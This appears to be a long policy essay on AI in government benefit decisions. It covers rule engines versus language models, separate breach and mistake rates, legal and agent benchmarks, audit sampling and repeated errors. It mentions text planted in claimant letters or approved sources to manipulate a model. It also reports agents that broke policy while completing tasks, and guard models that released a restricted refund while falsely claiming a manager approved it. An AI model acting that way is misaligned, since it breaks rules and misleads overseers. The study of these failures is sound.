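This approach has advantages. The model might correctly decide that a loan from a sister isn't income, even if nobody had written a rule about loans. It could also handle acts missing from the register. The strongest example in its favour is the Targeted Compliance Framework. A fixed check built on the old wording would have kept approving cancellations, while a model that read the current section each time might have detected the amendment.

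Little evidence shows which approach is more reliable. *ToolGuardian* (2026) compared a formal rules engine, a simpler set of programmed rules and a language model that had the full policy in its prompt. Each classified all 20 scenarios correctly. The researchers note that the set was small and that they designed it together with the rules, so the result shows only that each approach can apply a clear policy to cases it fits.

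The stronger objection to self-interpretation is that it weakens the agency's control over how it applies the law. When the same model recommends a cancellation and decides whether it is lawful, one misreading can lead it to recommend an unlawful cancellation and then approve it. A model may also read a provision differently after an update, or when a claimant's letter contains text designed to mislead it. The model's reading has no legal standing of its own, so the agency has to defend it in court as the agency's reading. That is difficult if the model interpreted the law differently for two people in the same position on the same day. A fixed check at least repeats the same mistake every time, which makes the mistake easier to find but also means it affects more people.

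*The Harness Is the Contract* (Kereopa-Yorke, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that a fixed layer makes the choice of model matter less. Without the layer, ten models differed widely in how often they refused to answer questions about South Australian public services. Adding it shrank the gap by more than three-quarters. However, the study tested answers to questions, not decisions to stop payments, and its lead author also works for Microsoft, which made some of the models. Blycha and colleagues also report that a system with an early version of this layer was easier to manipulate through instructions planted in its approved sources than one without it, until the researchers added an integrity check. A benefits office would therefore have to guard its register as carefully as its payments database.

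In *ActGov* (2026), fixed rules decide whether an agent may act, and a language model only extracts certain facts for the rules to use. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), software blocks an act until a language model judges that the agent has met every condition the policy sets for it. At the benefits office, an *ActGov*-style model might report that Tomas's letter disputes the cancellation, and a rule would then refer the case. A *PolicyGuide*-style model would itself judge whether an officer had considered the letter. *ActGov* suits government better because a lawyer can read the rules that decide whether the agent may act. But those rules depend on the facts the model extracts, so if it classifies Tomas's letter as a change of address, the rule will not refer the case.

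AULA's rule for machine-learning components may offer a way to get some of the benefit of a capable model without relying on it for authority. Under the rule, such a component can turn an approval into a referral or a refusal, but never a refusal into an approval. After the fixed check has passed a case, the benefits office could have a model read the current act and the whole file, and refer the case to an officer if something looks wrong. The model could catch an amendment missing from the register, but it could not cancel Ines's payment, however high its confidence about her income. This arrangement produces more referrals. If the model flags one case in five and is usually wrong, officers will soon start dismissing its flags unread.

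## Measuring breaches of authority and mistakes separately

An agency choosing between AI systems will usually ask how often each one gets the right answer, but Ines's cancellation would count as a right answer even though it was unlawful.

Suppose two systems each cancel 100,000 payments. The act lets the commissioner cancel a payment once "satisfied" that someone earns more than $600 a week, so a cancellation based on an honest error about income is mistaken but still within authority. System A is right in 98 percent of its cancellations and always stays within its power. System B is right in 99.5 percent, but because of a faulty setting, it sends no notice in 10,000 cases. In the table, B's wrong outcomes are assumed to be spread evenly across its cancellations.

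| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Within authority, right outcome | 98,000 | 89,550 |
| Within authority, wrong outcome | 2,000 | 450 |
| No notice, right outcome | 0 | 9,950 |
| No notice, wrong outcome | 0 | 50 |

On accuracy alone, B is clearly better, with a quarter of A's errors. But 9,950 of its cancellations are open to challenge even though their outcome is right, about 20 times as many as its 500 wrong ones. A court might let some of them stand if notice could not have made a difference. B's accuracy may be lower than it looks, because an auditor who compares outcomes with the office's files cannot know what those 10,000 people would have said in reply.

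The number of decisions that were both lawful and right is also a poor basis for choosing between the systems. It favours A, by 98,000 to 89,550, but B will be the better system once the office corrects the setting. A's 2,000 errors may have no simple remedy. The office can see this only if it counts breaches of authority and mistakes separately.

### A rate for each failure

| Rate | Definition | Who can measure it |
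|---|---|---|
| Breach rate | Decisions outside at least one authority limit, as a share of all decisions | Lawyers and auditors who have the statute, the delegations and the full record, subject to the courts |
| Mistake rate | Wrong or poor outcomes, as a share of the decisions made within authority | Experienced officers who decide a sample of cases again, or a tribunal |
| Unknown rate | Decisions whose records do not show whether they met every limit, as a share of all decisions | Anyone who can check whether the records are complete |

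System A has a breach rate of zero and a mistake rate of 2 percent. System B has a breach rate of 10 percent and a mistake rate of 0.5 percent. Where the law allows discretion, the office also needs to know how often careful officers disagree, because a mistake rate of 2 percent means little if two such officers would differ on 6 percent of the same files.

American agencies already make a similar distinction for payments. The Government Accountability Office's *Improper Payments* put federal agencies' improper payments at about $186 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. Overpayments made up $153.1 billion and underpayments $10 billion. Another $8.4 billion was "technically improper", meaning that the right recipient got the right amount but the agency broke a legal rule in paying it. The report's example is an agency that paid without first getting a legally required signature. For a further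 $14.3 billion, the paperwork did not show whether the payment was proper. These categories cover payments, so they are less helpful for unlawful refusals and cancellations.

The US food benefit programme, SNAP, comes closer. Its national payment error rate was 10.93 percent in the 2024 fiscal year, according to USDA (2025), the agriculture department that runs it, and fell slightly to 10.62 percent in 2025, according to USDA (2026). USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) reports a separate "case and procedural error rate" for cases in which a state denied, suspended or ended benefits. In fiscal year 2024 this rate was 43.81 percent, and ranged from 7.07 percent in South Dakota to 82.30 percent in Georgia. It does not measure breaches alone, because it counts wrong decisions together with procedural faults such as defective notices, and it comes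 from a different set of cases than the payment error rate. Even so, a state that tracked only its payment accuracy would miss most of these faults. New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* explains that the federal government judges the state on both rates and on timeliness.

Investigations of automated systems have tended to measure either breaches of authority or mistakes, but not both. The Commonwealth Ombudsman counted unlawful cancellations under the Targeted Compliance Framework, but not how often officers misjudged people's excuses. Michigan's reviews of MiDAS counted accusations that the agency later withdrew. The Home Office counted faulty asylum summaries, but that count does not show how many caseworkers decided a claim without considering the transcript.

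### How well models apply rules

The models' progress is easiest to follow in tax, because each return has a definite answer. *TaxCalcBench* (July 2025) found that the best models calculated fewer than a third of its US returns correctly. They used the wrong tax tables, made arithmetic errors and misjudged eligibility. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) used a later version of the test, with returns written by accountants. GPT-6 got 38 percent of them right when it worked directly from the taxpayer's details and the instructions, and 66 percent when it could also search the web. When it instead turned the tax forms into a program and ran that, it got 95 percent right, and 100 percent after debugging.

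Statutes are harder to apply than forms, because the people who wrote the form have already settled many questions of interpretation. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 problems in which a model must apply US tax, housing or immigration law, or an airline's baggage policy, to a set of facts. On a subset chosen for its difficulty, the best model calculated 44.4 percent of tax amounts correctly. The best score for predicting immigration appeals was 71.5 out of 100, on a measure that gives equal weight to appeals allowed and appeals dismissed. That subset included only 28 appeals, so the margin of error is wide, and all these models date from 2025 or earlier.

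Benefits are the most relevant area here. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests models on the kind of question a SNAP claimant might ask. The best model in June answered 71.7 percent correctly. Vals AI reports that the best score had reached 76.93 percent by October, though on a revised version of the test. Answering a claimant's question is also a different task from deciding a claim with the whole file available.

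All of these scores measure whether the answer was right. A model could answer every SNAP question correctly and still be used by an office that sends no notices.

### How often agents keep to a procedure

Tests of AI agents come closer to measuring breaches, because an agent can reach the right result in a forbidden way. A popular test, τ-bench, has an agent serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline under a written policy. It counts a task as a success if the company's records end up with the right changes.

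In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) applied six checks to the successes of three models, such as whether the agent followed the policy, described it accurately and did what it told the customer it had done. Between 27 and 78 percent of the successes failed at least one check, depending on the model and the setting. In the shop, Mistral-Large-3 had a success rate of 68 percent and Kimi-K2-Thinking had 61 percent. When success also required passing every check, Mistral's rate fell to 16 percent and Kimi's to 27 percent. An agency that chose by results alone would have picked the worse model, just as it might pick System B.

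Only one of the six checks tests whether the agent's actions complied with the policy. GPT-5 passed it in 91 percent of runs in the shop and 84 percent at the airline. GPT-5 was also the judge, which is a reason for caution, but Cao and colleagues reviewed 131 of the tainted airline successes by hand and agreed with about 94 or 95 percent of its findings.

*PolicyGuide* separates forbidden actions from omitted steps, such as failing to confirm a customer's identity. An omitted step is more like a missing notice, and a filter that inspects one action at a time can easily overlook it. The system therefore tracks the whole procedure and shows the agent which steps remain. With GPT-5.4, it raised the share of tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts from 42 to 62 percent. The gain was largest in telecoms (from 19 to 61 percent), where the procedures have the most steps. *PolicyGuard*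 (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested an earlier design by the same team on airline tasks with models from three companies and found gains of 6 to 12 points.

Some breaches occur because the agent lacks a relevant fact. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studied actions that a user had approved and that looked sensible, but that broke a policy because of information the agent didn't have. At the benefits office, an agent might see Ruth's wages and an officer's approval but not that the officer's delegation ended yesterday. An agent can also wrongly apply an approval from one case to another. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026), some small models acting as guards released a restricted refund and then reported that a manager had approved it, when the approval was for a similar refund.

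None of these agent tests measures statutory authority. They use company policies, which a company can waive, but an agency cannot waive a notice that parliament requires. In τ-bench the agent also receives the whole policy at the start. The limits on an official's authority are spread across an act, a delegation document and case law, so a model that follows a shop's policy 91 percent of the time might do much worse with a benefits act.

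### Grading code against someone's reading of the law

A model that turns a statute into code can faithfully copy a misreading of the statute. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, tested this on a Korean law that decides which companies count as small or medium-sized, a status that brings tax and procurement benefits. Bae wrote one version of the rules by hand and had four language models write others. Bae compared the models' code with the handwritten version, as is usual, and also with what 1,677 listed companies had said about their own status in annual reports, over nine years and 10,901 company-years.

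When Gemini 3.8 Flash received exactly the right provisions, its code agreed with Bae's version 98.9 percent of the time but with the companies' reports only 89.0 percent of the time. Bae's version agreed with the reports 89.1 percent of the time. The model had reproduced one person's reading almost perfectly, including many of its disagreements with the reports.

The companies' reports are not authoritative either, since some companies probably described themselves wrongly. Bae's rules also leave out a test of whether a company is independent of a larger group. But the comparison showed which cases needed closer examination. Agreement dropped to 76.8 percent for companies within 20 percent of a revenue ceiling. A temporary provision outside the main text of the statute, which let companies keep their old status until March 2018, made more difference than later changes to the ceilings. Lawyers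 can read part of this provision in two ways, and no court has chosen between them. The reports matched Bae's reading in 130 of the 189 company-years where the choice mattered. A test with a single answer key would have marked one reading wrong even though the legal question is open.

An agency's compliance with its own manual is weak evidence that it has legal authority for its decisions. Code that perfectly implemented Robodebt's unlawful income averaging would have scored 100 percent when tested against the department's instructions.

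### Whether reviewers notice unlawful outputs

Most research on human oversight is about wrong answers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate and, in some conditions, widened the racial disparity in them. It also cites a study in which Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their old habits. In another study it cites, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. The reviewers in these studies judged predictions or diagnoses, and none of the studies tested whether reviewers could tell that a decision was unlawful.

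Guidance on oversight leaves a similar gap. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) has a template for describing what an overseer should do, and illustrates it with a tool that evaluates job applicants. The overseer has to check whether the tool's evaluation suits each applicant, whether the tool works properly across the group and whether it discriminates. These checks are sensible for an employer, but a public agency would also need to check that the law permits the decision at all.

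Reviewers in live systems have missed unlawful steps while catching ordinary errors, as the staff who rechecked Deanna Amato's Robodebt did.

An agency could measure this weakness quite cheaply by taking 200 old files, removing the notice from 20, putting an expired delegation in another 20 and a wrong income in 20 more, and counting how many of each its officers catch. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that reviewers' errors are often hard to measure because someone first has to know the unbiased, correct outcome. Removing a notice avoids that problem because the experimenter knows it is missing. The officers should not know which files are test files, and none of the altered decisions should take effect.

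### What an auditor should sample

An auditor who starts from complaints will mostly see wrong outcomes, so the audit has to draw from all completed decisions, including those that look right. A program can check every record for a notice and a delegation, so people need to read only a sample, to judge whether the outcome was right and whether the officer considered any reply to the notice.

A random sample is good at finding common faults. Among 300 of System B's cancellations, about 30 would lack a notice, but only one or two would have the wrong outcome. Random sampling is much less reliable for finding faults in provisions that rarely apply. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 cancellations concern people in hospital, who have a higher income limit that the system ignores. A random sample of 300 would have a 22 percent chance of including none of them, while an auditor who pulled 30 hospital files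 would see the fault at once.

Tests of tax software have the same weakness. Han and colleagues measured how much of their 2024 tax program each set of test returns covered. A set with at most two returns per form covered 94.6 percent of the program's cells but only 44 percent of its branches, the alternative paths for different circumstances. Even 51 returns covered only 73.1 percent of the branches. In a program that applies a statute, the untested branches would include many of the statute's exceptions.

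The auditor should therefore add cases from each exception, from just above and below each threshold, and from the months around any change in the law, as well as cases where the person never replied. The auditor can then weight the results to estimate the overall rates. Submitting the same facts in differently written letters is also useful. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) tests models in a similar way, including on whether someone qualifies for a US benefit.

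The answer key needs checking too. When Han and colleagues compared 50 cells of a model's tax program with the reference version, seven differed. Six were the model's errors, but the seventh was an error in the reference, which gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 allowance instead of $200,000. Wu and Gong read all 600 records of their agents' behaviour and changed 32 of the original labels. In Bae's study, correcting about 2 percent of the labels changed a nearly even split over the disputed provision into a clear lean toward one side. A lawyer who had no part in writing the agency's rules should prepare the answer key for breaches, using tribunal decisions as well as the statute.

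### The same error many times

Suppose 100 officers decide 1,000 cases each and get 2 percent wrong. Their 2,000 errors will be fairly scattered, because one officer is too strict and another misreads payslips. A single system with the same error rate may make all 2,000 errors about the same kind of person. Someone in that group would get a wrong decision from the system every time they applied.

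Second opinions also lose their value when they come from the same model. If three officers each err independently in 2 percent of yes-or-no cases, a majority of them will be wrong in only about 0.12 percent. Running one model three times may not reduce errors at all. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on rules with exceptions to exceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 7 of the 68 cases about an invented spacecraft law, and when each of those seven was run another ten times, it was wrong all 70 times. Every failure in that first round of tests was a rejection of someone or something that met the rules. Simpson, Kozak and Doake work for a company that sells a rules engine as an alternative, so they have an interest in this result, but they have published the cases and the test code.

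One wrong line of code can do the same. Han and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's program for the 2024 tax forms calculated 91.4 percent of cells correctly but only 35.3 percent of returns. The main reason was a mistake in the line that calculates the refund, which made every return with a refund wrong.

Errors of this kind are easier to correct once someone notices them. The office can find all 10,000 of System B's missing notices with one search, whereas it would have to reopen the files of 100 officers to find the notices they missed. But a model can also change before anyone notices the errors. Simpson and colleagues found that most of Claude's failures had disappeared a month later, although the model's name was the same. Even with such an improvement, two people with identical facts could get different decisions in March and April, and an audit from March no longer describes the system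 in use. An agency should keep using the same version where its supplier allows this, and repeat the audit whenever the version changes.

### Whether better models narrow the gaps

Better models make fewer mistakes, as the tax results show, and they also use tools better. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) let models search a statute instead of reading all of it in the prompt. GPT-5.2's score on difficult tax amounts rose from 30 to 60 percent, while the score of a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B, fell from 34 to 11 percent. An agency that buys a cheaper model and adds the same tools may therefore end up with more mistakes.

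Greater ability should also reduce some breaches, because a stronger model is more likely to follow a long procedure, spot an exception or point out that the file contains no notice. In Cao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 complied with the written policy far more often than Mistral-Large-3, whose compliance rate was 50 percent in the shop tests and 36 percent in the airline tests.

Other breaches do not depend on the model's ability. A model cannot supply a delegation that nobody signed or a statute that parliament never passed, and it cannot detect that a delegation has expired if its tools do not show this. The office has to deal with these breaches by changing its records, its procedures or the law, and an authority check can then enforce the changes.

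Higher accuracy may let such breaches last longer. Of the 10,000 people who got no notice from System B, the 50 with wrong outcomes are the most likely to complain. If the system became 99.9 percent accurate and the faulty setting stayed, only 10 people would have wrong outcomes.
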